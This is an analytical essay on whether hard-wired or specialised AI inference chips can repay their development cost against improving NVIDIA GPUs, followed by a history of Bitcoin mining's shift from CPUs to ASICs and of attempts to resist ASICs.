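In September 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill with a lot of computing power but comparatively little memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, argued that splitting prefill from decode needs different hardware for each phase to reach its full potential. Two months later the mix of work began to shift. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, date the rapid growth of AI agents to November 2025, when use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took off.

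A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times in one session, and each call includes most of what came before. Quilici and colleagues recorded such sessions to replay as a benchmark. In their tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. The KV cache from earlier calls can cover more than 95% of the input, which leaves about 4,400 tokens to prefill in a typical request. That is about half the prefill of the older benchmark, which used 8,000 tokens of new input, but the agent's cache holds 11 times as many tokens.

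Memory capacity matters more for this kind of work. NVIDIA's B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200. A group of B300s running 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once had 91% of the input in HBM. The B200s, running 196 sessions, had only 73% in HBM and had to fetch almost 20% from the host computer's slower memory. NVIDIA itself added hardware for decode by obtaining Groq's technology three months after it announced its prefill chip.

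Model designs have also moved in different directions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and doesn't fit on a single B200 server. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention in many of its layers with GatedDeltaNet, whose memory stays the same size as the text grows. A chip with its memory sized for one of these models would be poorly suited to the other.

These changes hurt fixed-function chips most. Programmable inference chips such as Jalapeño can adapt, as long as their balance of memory and arithmetic is close enough to what the new workload needs.

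### One fleet for many jobs

GPUs can train a model, serve it to customers and later move to less demanding work. The H200, from the Hopper generation before Blackwell, can still compete with the B200 on cost when it serves DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users, according to Quilici and colleagues. It falls behind with many users because it has too little HBM. A chip with one model's weights in its wiring can't be moved to other work in this way.

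OpenAI buys chips from several suppliers even though it has its own chip. It explains in a description of its infrastructure that different chips lead on different measures and that the leaders keep changing.

The flexibility of GPUs is expensive for small operators, though. Yuan and Long estimate that decode uses less than 10% of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. Operators can use the idle capacity by spreading a mixture-of-experts model over 96 to 320 GPUs and serving thousands of users at once, but only a handful of companies have that many customers, and they are also the ones that can best afford to design their own chips.

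High sales volumes also favour GPUs. A development cost of $184 million, the first estimate for the hard-wired GPT-OSS 120B, would add $184 to the price of each of a million GPUs, but $1.4 million to each of the 128 chips in eight hard-wired systems.

### The software cost of leaving

The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* attributes NVIDIA's position more to its CUDA software than to its chips. CUDA includes ready-made code and debugging tools that took years to build. An operator who moves to another chip has to replace much of this, including the kernels, which are the small programs that carry out each step of a model.

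AMD's experience shows how much kernels matter, even on GPUs. Quilici and colleagues tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, using the open-source serving program SGLang. At 150 tokens per second for each user, NVIDIA's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's. Tokens would have cost less on NVIDIA's chips even if AMD's had been free, because the operator still pays for power and hosting. With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, AMD's chips beat NVIDIA's GB300 rack on cost at some speeds. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap but later changed its mind (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*).

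NVIDIA's older GPUs need continuing work as well. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Hopper GPUs served DeepSeek R1 well because engineers kept improving the kernels. Nobody has done the same for Kimi K3, so Hopper runs it poorly. Moving between NVIDIA generations can also require new software. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Hopper's fastest kernels don't run on Blackwell. Blackwell's do run on Rubin, but engineers will have to rewrite many of them for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. The advantage of staying with NVIDIA is that many customers need the same kernels, so one team's work benefits the rest.

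### Faster GPUs with each generation

The saving from a specialised chip depends on the GPUs available when it arrives, which are usually better than those on sale when its design began. CoreWeave measured DeepSeek R1 on Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and reported 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as on GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack. NVIDIA claims up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt, and one-tenth the cost per token.

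The tenfold figure compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues repeated the comparison with software from July 2026 and found smaller gains.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Rubin's gain in tokens per megawatt | Rubin's gain in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2× over GB300 | about 1.5× over GB200 |
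| 200 | about 4× over GB300 | about 3× over GB200 |
| 300 | 5.4× over GB300 | about 5× over GB300 |

The summary of the same analysis gives Rubin a 5.4-fold lead over the GB200, but in the detailed results that figure is for the GB300 at 300 tokens per second. The GB200 can't reach that speed and the GB300 barely can, which inflates the ratio. At ordinary speeds, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt. The cost gains are smaller because Rubin costs more to own, at $3.57 per GPU-hour compared with $1.84 for the GB200. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's measurements, which came from a pre-production rack.

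GPU designers also adopt ideas from narrower chips. Matrix instructions have already removed most of the instruction overhead that specialised chips once avoided. Rubin can store weights as 3-bit codes, each of which selects one of eight values from a small table. Every block of 512 weights has its own table, bringing the total to 3.125 bits per weight. The weights of Kimi K3 would then occupy 1,094 GB and fit on four Rubin packages, compared with 1,488 GB and six packages in a common 4-bit format. Taalas needed a custom chip for its 3-bit format, whereas a Rubin owner can use a 3-bit format and still load other models.

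### The payback condition

A specialised chip repays its development cost if

**tokens served × saving per token > initial cost + cost of later revisions**

The saving on each token is the cost of producing it on a GPU minus the cost of producing it on the specialised chip, including manufacturing and power. Only tokens that customers want count, so the total saving stops growing when they move to another model.

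Liu and colleagues estimated in August 2025 that their 16-chip system would cost $184 million to develop and $44.3 million for each new set of weights. Suppose it saves $0.08 per million tokens. The number of tokens needed to repay the initial cost is

$184 million ÷ $0.08 per million tokens = 2.3 quadrillion tokens

At 249,960 tokens per second, one system running at full speed all year produces 7.9 trillion tokens and saves about $630,000. To repay the $184 million, the operator needs about 290 such systems if the model lasts one year, or 97 if it lasts three.

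The table varies the saving and the model's life. The last column adds $88.6 million for two updates during the three years.

| Saving per million tokens | Tokens to repay $184 million | Systems needed, one-year life | Systems needed, three-year life | Three-year life with two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 9.2 quadrillion | 1,167 | 389 | 576 |
| $0.08 | 2.3 quadrillion | 292 | 97 | 144 |
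| $0.50 | 368 trillion | 47 | 16 | 23 |
| $12 | 15 trillion | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These figures hold only if the systems are busy day and night. If demand fills only half their capacity, the operator needs twice as many systems to save the same amount. Paying for an annual update alone requires the savings from 70 systems at $0.08 per million tokens.

### From 5,555 times the speed to 8.57 times the value

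The last row of the table is close to the comparison that Liu and colleagues made. They measured their system as 5,555 times as fast as an H100, but because it also costs much more, they report only 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar over three years, or 8.57 times with annual updates.

One comparison sets eight hard-wired systems against a cluster of 10,000 H100s. At the measured speed, the eight systems do the work of 44,440 H100s, or 4.44 times as much as the cluster. Over three years they cost $186.2 million, almost all of it for developing and making the chips, while the cluster costs $530.4 million, or 2.85 times as much. The hard-wired systems therefore produce 12.65 times as much per dollar (4.44 × 2.85). Two updates raise their cost to $274.8 million, which reduces the cost ratio to 1.93 and the advantage in output per dollar to 8.57.

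The comparison is weak because it assumes a very low baseline of 45 tokens per second for each H100. At that rate, a million tokens cost $12.46 on the H100s and $0.98 on the eight hard-wired systems. At 4,700 tokens per second, half its theoretical maximum, an H100 would produce a million tokens for $0.12, and the hard-wired systems would be about eight times as expensive as the GPUs.

Building more systems would lower the cost per token, because most of the $184 million is fixed. The $44.3 million estimate for an update gives a rough idea of what each extra system costs. Photomasks account for $36.9 million of it, and wafers, testing and packaging for $7.4 million. If the $7.4 million pays for the chips in eight systems, each system costs about $1.2 million including its server and electricity, or $0.05 per million tokens over three years. The saving against a well-used H100 is then $0.07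 per million tokens, close to the $0.08 in the worked example.

A short model life gives the operator less time to repay the development cost and to get full use from the chips. If customers abandon the model after one year, the $1.2 million buys a third as many tokens, at $0.15 per million. That is more than the GPU's $0.12, so no volume would repay the development cost. GPU owners avoid this loss by moving the hardware to the next model. The $0.15 may be too high, however, because $7.4 million for 128 chips is $58,000 each, almost twice the $30,000 that Liu and colleagues assume for a whole H100. Large orders should cost much less per chip. At a tenth of that price, even a one-year life would save about $0.07 per million tokens.

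The GPU's cost will change too. If a new generation cuts it by a third, from $0.12 to $0.08, the saving over three years falls from $0.07 to $0.03. A threefold cut would eliminate the saving, unless the hard-wired design also moved to a newer manufacturing process. NVIDIA could also lower its prices. AI News reports an estimated profit margin of 75% on its high-end processors.

Smaller models need less money up front. Liu and colleagues estimate initial costs of $38 million for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, $69 million for a model with 32 billion, and $462 million for Kimi K2 with a trillion. The $38 million estimate is plausible, since Taalas spent $30 million on its HC1. But small models are already cheap to run on GPUs. An H200 running Llama 3.1 8B at a batch of 206 could in theory produce 13,900 tokens per second. If it cost as much to own as an H100, those tokens would cost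 about $0.04 per million. Even a hard-wired chip that cost nothing to make or run couldn't save more than that, so repaying $38 million would take at least 950 trillion tokens. At Taalas's reported speed, about 600 HC1 cards could produce them in three years. That is a modest number of cards, but customers would have to want 10 million tokens per second from an 8-billion-weight model throughout those three years.

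### The two-for-two rule

Engineers have a quicker test for whether a specialised chip is worth designing. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, restate a rule from their group's earlier work on ASIC Clouds, datacentres filled with large arrays of chips designed for one job. The chip at least breaks even if both of these hold:

- The existing cost of the computation is more than twice the NRE.
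- The new system cuts the total cost of each operation by more than half.

For example, they suppose that YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos between formats, and that a chip for this costs $10 million to develop. The chip passes the first test because the yearly spending is three times the development cost. It passes the second if it doubles both energy efficiency and performance per dollar of hardware.

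The rule follows from the payback condition. Suppose the computation now costs *T* a year, and the new chip makes it *k* times cheaper, leaving a cost of *T* ÷ *k*. The chip repays its NRE within a year if

***T* ÷ NRE > *k* ÷ (*k* − 1)**

The right-hand side is 2 when *k* = 2, which gives the rule its name, and 3 when *k* = 1.5. It never falls below 1, so even an enormous improvement can't repay the NRE if the operator spends less than that amount on the computation. Khazraee and colleagues found that most published accelerator designs pass the efficiency test by several orders of magnitude, and concluded that NRE was the main obstacle.

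With an NRE of $184 million, a hard-wired model would have to replace at least $368 million a year of GPU inference. AI News reports that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on running ChatGPT in 2025 and expected to spend about $14 billion in 2026. A model that accounted for 2.6% of the 2026 figure would meet that minimum. OpenAI's most popular models probably reach that share, though they may be much larger than 120 billion weights and so cost more to hard-wire.

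The second test is harder for language models than it was for video. The hard-wired system reduces the cost from $0.12 to $0.05, a 2.4-fold improvement, when compared with an H100 running at half its theoretical speed. The improvement is only 1.2-fold over an H100 running at full theoretical speed, and the H100 is two generations behind Rubin. The test is also hard for programmable inference chips such as Jalapeño, which produces almost the same number of tokens per dollar as Rubin and so would fail against it unless speculative decoding gives Jalapeño a large further gain.

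A chip can pass both tests in its first year and still lose money if GPUs improve during development. Designers therefore need to aim well above a twofold improvement. If the cost of GPU inference halves before the chip arrives, a fourfold improvement at the start of the project shrinks to twofold by the end, and the operator's yearly spending on the same work also halves.

### How long models stay in service

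Liu and colleagues assume that a language model stays in production for about three years, with GPT-4 as their example, and that its owner changes the weights every year. Some models fall out of use sooner. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and in July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues described it as no longer widely used. But CoreWeave, which had just published its benchmark of R1, called it one of the models behind the current growth in agents. Neither gave usage figures.

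TechInsights gives a reason to expect models to last longer. Business customers usually choose a specific model and build their software around it, so the supplier has to keep that model running after better ones appear. But a supplier may keep an old model available for years with only a small fraction of its earlier traffic, and a hard-wired chip needs that traffic to repay its cost.

A model's weights change more often than its architecture. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues listed GLM 5.2 among the modern models they would have preferred to see in CoreWeave's test. A month later, Quilici and colleagues were testing GLM 5.3, the same 744-billion-weight model with additional training. A GPU operator can switch between the two by loading a new file. An operator using a hard-wired chip has to approximate the change with a LoRA adapter, order new chips, or keep serving the older version.

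Manufacturing delays shorten the time a hard-wired chip has to earn back its cost. If demand for a model lasts 18 months from its release, chips that arrive after two months, as Taalas promises, have 16 months to do so, while chips that arrive after nine months have only nine. With a saving of $0.08 per million tokens and an initial cost of $184 million, the operator needs 219 systems to break even in 16 months and 389 to break even in nine.

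Some jobs don't need the newest model. A company that sorts support messages or translates product descriptions may keep the same weights for years if the results are good enough. Hard-wiring suits these jobs best, but the operator has to know in advance which jobs will stay the same.

### Cutting the cost of a new chip

Supporters of specialised chips reply that NRE and delay are both falling. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-OSS 120B, moving the weights into the wiring cuts photomask costs from $6 billion to $480 million, and sharing most of the masks among the chips cuts them further, to $65 million.

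In January 2026 Liu and colleagues lowered their estimate of total NRE to between $59 million and $124 million. At $0.08 per million tokens, this shortens the payback from 290 system-years to between 94 and 196. They also raised the cost advantage they claim with annual updates from 8.57-fold to between 42- and 80-fold. But they kept the 5,555-fold gain in throughput, so the new figure has the same weakness as the old one. The lower NRE helps the hard-wired design whichever GPU speed is right.

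Designers can also save on masks by using an older manufacturing process. Khazraee and colleagues (2017) put the cost of a set of masks at $5.7 million at 16 nanometres, $2.25 million at 28 and $700,000 at 65. An older process is good enough for many specialised chips because their designs are so much more efficient than a general-purpose processor. A hard-wired language model benefits less, because larger transistors leave room for fewer weights on each chip. The model therefore needs more chips, each with some masks of its own.

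AI can reduce the labour of designing a chip and writing its software. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance made Jalapeño's matrix engine 10% smaller and another block of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller, and improved the speed and power use of both. Codex then wrote much of the software. Some of the chip's kernels run to about 3,000 lines, so this help also reduces the work of rewriting code, the main obstacle to leaving CUDA. But GPU makers can use the same tools. AMD is using AI agents to write kernels for its GPUs, and The Next Web suggests that such agents could also strengthen NVIDIA's position.

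Cheaper engineering can't remove the whole NRE, because masks account for $64.6 million of the original $184 million. If AI halved everything else, the total would still be $124 million. The cost of new masks for each update and the time needed to manufacture the chips would stay the same.

The payback condition also leaves out a benefit that matters to the largest operators. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has more trouble getting electricity for its datacentres than getting money or floor space. A chip that produces more tokens per megawatt would let the company sell more tokens from the same site, even if each token cost as much as on a GPU. This may be the best argument for Jalapeño, which roughly matches Rubin on cost but produces more tokens per megawatt. Hard-wired chips could benefit even more, if real chips achieve the energy savings seen in simulation.

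### Nine months or sixteen?

Jalapeño is the main evidence that companies can now design a competitive chip quickly, but accounts differ on how long it took. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and calls this possibly the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

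The two accounts probably count from different starting points. Nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, so the longer count would include about seven months of recruiting and early planning. But Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024, so OpenAI's "initial design" must refer to a later stage. OpenAI also describes the nine months as "from design to production", which overstates what was done in that time, since production comes after tape-out.

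Customers wait much longer to benefit by either count. The first deployments were due about two and a half years after hiring began, and most of the production a year after that. By August 2026 the factory was making a revised version of the chip, which delivers about 25% more performance per watt. Rubin reached tape-out only a month before Jalapeño but got to customers sooner.

This schedule works for a programmable chip, which will run whatever models are popular in 2027, but not for a hard-wired one. If designers started a hard-wired chip from scratch when a model came out and worked at Jalapeño's pace, they would need more than three years to reach full production, longer than Liu and colleagues expect the model to last. Hard-wiring can therefore pay for itself only if the shared layers are ready beforehand and a new model needs only new wiring.

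## How Bitcoin mining moved from CPUs to ASICs, and what carries over

Bitcoin mining moved from general-purpose processors to single-purpose chips in four years. The new chips were so much better that nobody can now profitably mine bitcoin on a CPU or GPU. Taylor (2017) expected datacentres to use specialised chips for other very large jobs too, including video conversion and neural networks. How much of mining's history applies to inference depends on how similar the two computations are.

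### Proof of work

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, and about every ten minutes they add a batch of new transactions, called a block. Companies and individuals known as miners compete to supply the next block. The winner earns newly issued bitcoins plus the fees that users attach to their transactions. To win, a miner has to show that somebody has probably done a huge amount of computation. This scheme is called proof of work.

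Each block has an 80-byte header. It contains a fingerprint of the previous block, a fingerprint of the new transactions, the time, the difficulty setting and a number called the nonce, which the miner can choose freely. The miner runs the header through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a 256-bit number, then runs the result through SHA-256 again. The block is valid if the final number is below a target. Otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

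Miners have no known way to work out a good nonce in advance. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives the example of "ccaf" and "CCAF", which have completely different hashes. A miner therefore can't use the result of one try to choose the next nonce.

The target depends on the difficulty:

**target = 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ ÷ difficulty**

A hash is equally likely to be any number below 2²⁵⁶, so on average, finding a block takes about 4.3 billion tries multiplied by the difficulty. The difficulty was 1 when Bitcoin started in January 2009. By late July 2026 it was about 126 trillion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), which works out to 5.4 × 10²³ tries per block. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart, however much hardware the miners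 use.

### Why hashing suits a fixed circuit

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte pieces and mixes each piece in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. The header fills one piece and part of a second. The nonce is in the second, so a miner can process the first piece once and reuse the result for billions of nonces. Each try then takes 128 rounds, 64 to finish the first hash and 64 for the second.

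A mining chip can give each round of the hash its own circuit and connect the circuits in a line. On every clock cycle, a new nonce enters at one end, each unfinished hash moves forward one round, and a finished hash comes out the other end. Each round needs to hold only 96 bytes (the 32-byte running result and the 64-byte piece of input), whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 16 GB of weights. The chip can also count through the nonces itself and report only the rare successes, so almost no data enters or leaves it.

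Mining attempts are independent, so designers can fill a chip with copies of the same circuit, and a manufacturing fault in one copy affects only that copy's output. Bitcoin has also used the same hash function, double SHA-256, from the start. Replacing it would require nearly everyone who runs the software to accept the change, including miners whose machines would become worthless.

General-purpose processors are inefficient at hashing, as they were at H.264 video, because each instruction uses far more energy than the operation it starts. A fixed circuit can rotate a number by a set distance using only wires, but a processor needs at least one full instruction. NVIDIA reduced this kind of overhead for neural networks by adding matrix instructions, which don't help with SHA-256.

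### From CPUs to ASICs

The first miners used the CPUs in their own computers. Software for mining on GPUs appeared in September and October 2010. Enthusiasts hung five graphics cards over one cheap motherboard, and the most successful moved to warehouses, because each card could draw 300 W.

FPGA designs followed in June 2011. They used much less energy than GPUs but cost more to buy. Taylor describes a $1,060 board with four FPGAs that could do 860 million hashes per second on 39 W. GPUs with the same speed would have cost about $570 and drawn about 255 W. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the FPGA board saved about $1 a day, so it took about 15 months to recover the extra $490. The first ASICs arrived 19 months after the first FPGAs, so only the earliest buyers had time to save more than the extra purchase cost.

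*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early adopters organised and financed the Bitcoin ASIC industry themselves. ASICMiner, founded by three people in China in July 2012, raised about $160,000 online and had its own chips mining by the following February. Butterfly Labs, an American company whose photomasks cost about $500,000, took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day, before it had a working chip.

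These sums were small compared with mining revenue. In February 2013 miners earned 3,600 new bitcoins a day, worth about $28 million a year at the price then. Even if they spent only a tenth of that on computation, they would have spent more than five times what Butterfly Labs' masks cost. The ASICs were also expected to earn 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar of hardware as GPUs, so mining easily passed both parts of the two-for-two rule.

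The table gives the energy per trillion hashes for each type of hardware, mostly from Taylor's figures. The last row is a mining machine that the Singapore-based manufacturer Bitdeer (2026) launched in April 2026. The last column is the cost of running a billion hashes per second for a day, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Hardware | Year | Hashes per second | Joules per trillion hashes | Daily electricity for a billion hashes per second |
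|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: Intel Core i7-990X | 2011 | 33 million | 3,900,000 | $19 |
| GPU: AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 2012 | 675 million | 296,000 | $1.42 |
| FPGA: board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 chips | 2011 | 860 million | 45,000 to 70,000 | $0.22 to $0.33 |
| ASIC: ASICMiner, 130 nm | 2013 | 330 million per chip | 7,600 | $0.036 |
| ASIC: BitFury, 55 nm | 2013 | 2.5 billion per chip | 800 | $0.004 |
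| ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nm | 2016 | 13.5 trillion | 98 | $0.0005 |
| ASIC: Bitdeer SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 2026 | 886 trillion | 9.45 | $0.00005 |

The CPU figure uses Intel's rating of 130 W, but the hash rate Taylor gives is for an overclocked chip, which would have drawn more. The FPGA range comes from two power figures in his article. Earlier CPUs were much less efficient than the i7. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* reports that the best ASICs of its time used a millionth as much energy per hash as a 2009 CPU.

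Bitdeer's machine uses 9.45 picojoules for a double hash, which involves several thousand elementary operations. Reading a single 32-bit number from HBM4 takes about ten times as much energy. A mining chip would therefore be far less efficient if it had to read even one number from external memory for each double hash.

### How rising difficulty retired older machines

The network issues a fixed number of coins per day, and miners share them in proportion to their hash rates:

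**daily revenue = (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per day × price of a coin**

If the network's hash rate doubles and bitcoin's price stays the same, every existing machine earns half as much for the same electricity. Its owner should switch it off once the revenue no longer covers running costs.

In July 2017 the network did about 6 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second and issued 1,800 bitcoins a day, worth $2,500 each. Excluding transaction fees, miners earned $0.00075 a day for each billion hashes per second. To earn that, a GPU used $1.42 of electricity and ASICMiner's first chip used $0.036. BitFury's 2013 chip also lost money, and would have even with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Only the Antminer S9, at $0.0005, made a profit. Four years after the first ASICs arrived, newer ASICs had made them unprofitable, like the GPUs they had replaced.

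Earnings also fell quickly during a machine's life. Taylor calculates that mining difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks. At that rate, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in the first three months and 25% in the next three. Butterfly Labs had promised its ASICs for November 2012, but the chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, so the company had to redesign every machine. Clearing the backlog took nearly a year, and by then its customers had missed the most profitable months.

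Growth is much slower now, and sometimes negative. Difficulty fell by 19.9% between November 2025 and late July 2026 as mining became less profitable. The network's hash rate had recovered to more than 10²¹ hashes per second by late October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026).

### One large step, then better transistors

ASICMiner's first chip was about 40 times as energy-efficient as the HD 7970, even though it was made on a 130-nanometre process that was about a decade old and the GPU was made on a 28-nanometre one. If both chips had used the same process, the gain from specialising would have been larger. ASICs have since improved by another factor of 800, mostly because of better chip manufacturing.

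Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separate the two effects. They used the datasheets of more than 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to model how much faster a chip should become from better transistors alone. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by this figure:

**specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better transistors**

Between the end of 2012 and mid-2016, mining ASICs became 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves about 1.7 for better design, and design did not improve in the last two years of that period. The earlier move from CPUs to ASICs gained far more from design. By the paper's rounder figures, the best ASIC was 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an old AMD CPU and nearly 600 times as fast as the first ASIC, so the first ASIC was about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU. Its transistors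 were too old to explain much of that gain.

A blog post from SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, attributes the lack of later gains to "computational confinement". A simple, fixed function has a limited number of possible layouts, so a reasonable first design is already close to the best. The main later improvement, ASICBoost, shares some work between hashing attempts and gave a one-time gain of about 20%.

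Design still mattered while the first companies were competing. BitFury's hand-optimised 55-nanometre chip used 0.8 joules per billion hashes, while two rivals with newer 28-nanometre chips used more than 1.1. Both rivals went out of business, partly because BitFury had already deployed so many chips. But this kind of lead lasts only until someone combines a good design with the newer process.

Neural networks have left chip designers more room for improvement than mining did. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also compared FPGA designs for two image-recognition networks. The fastest design for one of them, AlexNet, was about 24 times as fast as the slowest, and across both networks specialisation returns improved by up to six times on chips only one process generation apart. They expected these returns to level off as the field matured, and noted that the fastest designs were already ahead because they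 used more of the chip. GPUs have kept improving since then, however, and Dally attributes little of the gain to better manufacturing. His estimate and theirs measure different things, but together they suggest that inference chips are further from their accelerator wall than mining chips were in 2016, and GPU designers can also use the remaining room for improvement.

### Bitmain and its rivals

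Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to make a mining ASIC by 2017. The Chinese company Bitmain came out far ahead. In the Cambridge survey, its machines provided 82.0% of participating firms' hash rate in June 2024, compared with 15.0% for MicroBT and 2.1% for Canaan, both also founded in China. Worldwide shares may differ, because the full sample covered 48% of the network and included few miners from Russia and none reporting from China. According to the report, competition is lacking because newcomers need money and expertise, and factory capacity is hard to get.

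Intel had money and expertise but soon left the Bitcoin mining market. In April 2022 it introduced Blockscale, a mining chip rated at up to 26 joules per trillion hashes, while Bitmain's best air-cooled machine of that year used 21.5. Bitcoin lost almost two thirds of its value during 2022, and in April 2023 Intel announced that it would discontinue the chip.

ASIC makers can also mine with their own machines instead of selling them. ASICMiner planned to do this from the start, partly so that Butterfly Labs would not be the only company with ASICs. According to Taylor, a company that runs its own chips can design the chip, the machine and the building together, and it can start mining without having to package, ship and set up the chips for customers. Saving a few weeks is worth a lot when most of the profit comes in the first few months.

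In 2025 makers had a less attractive reason to run machines themselves, since they couldn't sell them all. TheEnergyMag's *Arms Race Flips* (2025) reports that mining companies were buying fewer machines, while makers couldn't easily cut their wafer orders without losing their place at the factory. Bitdeer raised its own hash rate from 8.9 to 22.5 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second between December 2024 and July 2025, largely with machines it had made. Canaan's grew from less than 5 to more than 8 × 10¹⁸. Bitmain sold new customers a share of the output from machines it continued to host.

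A manufacturer may keep some control over machines it has sold. In April 2017 an anonymous researcher published a flaw, nicknamed Antbleed, in the firmware of Bitmain's Antminers. Every few minutes, each machine sent its serial number to a Bitmain server, and it stopped mining if the server replied "false". The firmware didn't check who had sent the reply, so an attacker who could redirect the connection could have shut the machine down. Bitmain said it had intended the feature to let owners disable stolen machines but had never finished it. The company then released firmware without the code. No one is known to have used the feature to stop a miner.

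Owners can protect themselves by replacing the firmware. In the Cambridge survey, 44.4% of the hash rate ran the maker's firmware, and the rest ran firmware from other companies or from the miners themselves. Only 31 firms answered that question.

### Attempts to keep ASICs out

Some designers of other digital currencies wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary computers, so they replaced SHA-256 with functions that they hoped would give specialised chips little advantage. Most of these functions require a lot of memory.

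Litecoin, launched in 2011, uses scrypt, which fills a block of memory with numbers and then reads them back in an unpredictable order. Litecoin set the block at only 128 KB so that hashes could be checked quickly. That is small enough to put in SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits, and scrypt ASICs were on sale by 2014. Bitdeer launched one in March 2026 that uses 149 joules per billion hashes (Bitdeer, 2026). An HD 7970 graphics card could do about 0.7 million hashes per second, so at 200 W it used nearly 2,000 times as much energy per hash.

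In 2016, the cryptocurrency Zcash chose Equihash as its mining algorithm. An Equihash miner has to find a set of matching numbers in a long list, which is fastest with well over 100 MB of memory. This delayed ASICs for less than two years. In May 2018, Bitmain announced an Equihash machine that was roughly ten times as energy-efficient as a good GPU.

Ethash, the function that Ethereum used from 2015, lasted longer. Each try reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, from random places in a table of several gigabytes. This gives a limit much like the one for decode:

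**hashes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes**

NVIDIA's RTX 3080 has a bandwidth of 760 GB per second, so it could do about 93 million hashes per second, and miners reached roughly that speed. Bitmain's first Ethash machine, in 2018, did 180 million hashes per second on 800 W, which made it no more efficient than the GPUs of the time. Its last major one, in 2022, did 2.4 billion on 1,920 W and used about a third as much energy per hash as a well-tuned RTX 3080. It had to read almost 20 TB per second to reach that speed, so its advantage came from using less energy to access memory. GPUs still did much of Ethereum's mining until September 2022, when the network abandoned proof of work.

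Monero, a currency designed for privacy, first tried changing its mining function regularly. After an update in April 2018 made existing ASICs useless for mining Monero, the network's hash rate fell by more than half, which suggests that ASICs had secretly been doing most of the mining. New ASICs seem to have appeared within months, and in November 2019 Monero adopted RandomX.

RandomX generates a random program for each attempt and runs it on a simulated processor, with a 2 GB table in memory. The programs contain branches, floating-point arithmetic and unpredictable memory reads, so an efficient chip for RandomX has to look a lot like a CPU. In 2023 Bitmain began selling a RandomX machine that did 212,000 hashes per second on 1,350 W, about as many hashes per joule as a good desktop CPU. The company has since advertised a machine more than twice as efficient, so RandomX limits the advantage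 of specialised hardware but doesn't eliminate it.

Of the four functions, only Ethash and RandomX kept general-purpose hardware competitive for several years, Ethash by making memory bandwidth the limit and RandomX by constantly changing the calculation. Both properties also occur in inference.

### Whether ASICs make a currency safer

A miner with more than half of a network's hash rate can rewrite recent blocks. It could pay for goods, receive them and then replace the block that contained the payment. It could also keep other people's transactions out of the ledger. Critics of ASICs argue that the chips make such a majority more likely, because a few companies supply the machines and only large firms with cheap electricity can run them profitably. A dominant maker could keep its best chips for itself, and a flaw like Antbleed could give one company or attacker power over thousands of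 machines.

Defenders of ASICs reply that single-use hardware gives its owners a stake in the currency. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, its price would fall and the attacker's machines would lose most of their value. The owner of a GPU could attack one currency and then switch to mining another, or to running neural networks. An attacker doesn't even need to own GPUs, since they are easy to rent.

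Smaller currencies provide some evidence for this. Bitcoin Gold split from Bitcoin in 2017 and adopted Equihash to keep ASICs out. In May 2018 an attacker gained most of its hash rate and stole about $18 million by spending the same coins twice. In 2025 a project called Qubic paid CPU owners more than they could earn elsewhere to mine Monero, and that September its miners replaced 18 blocks of Monero's ledger. Nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin, though its size may explain that as well as its hardware does.

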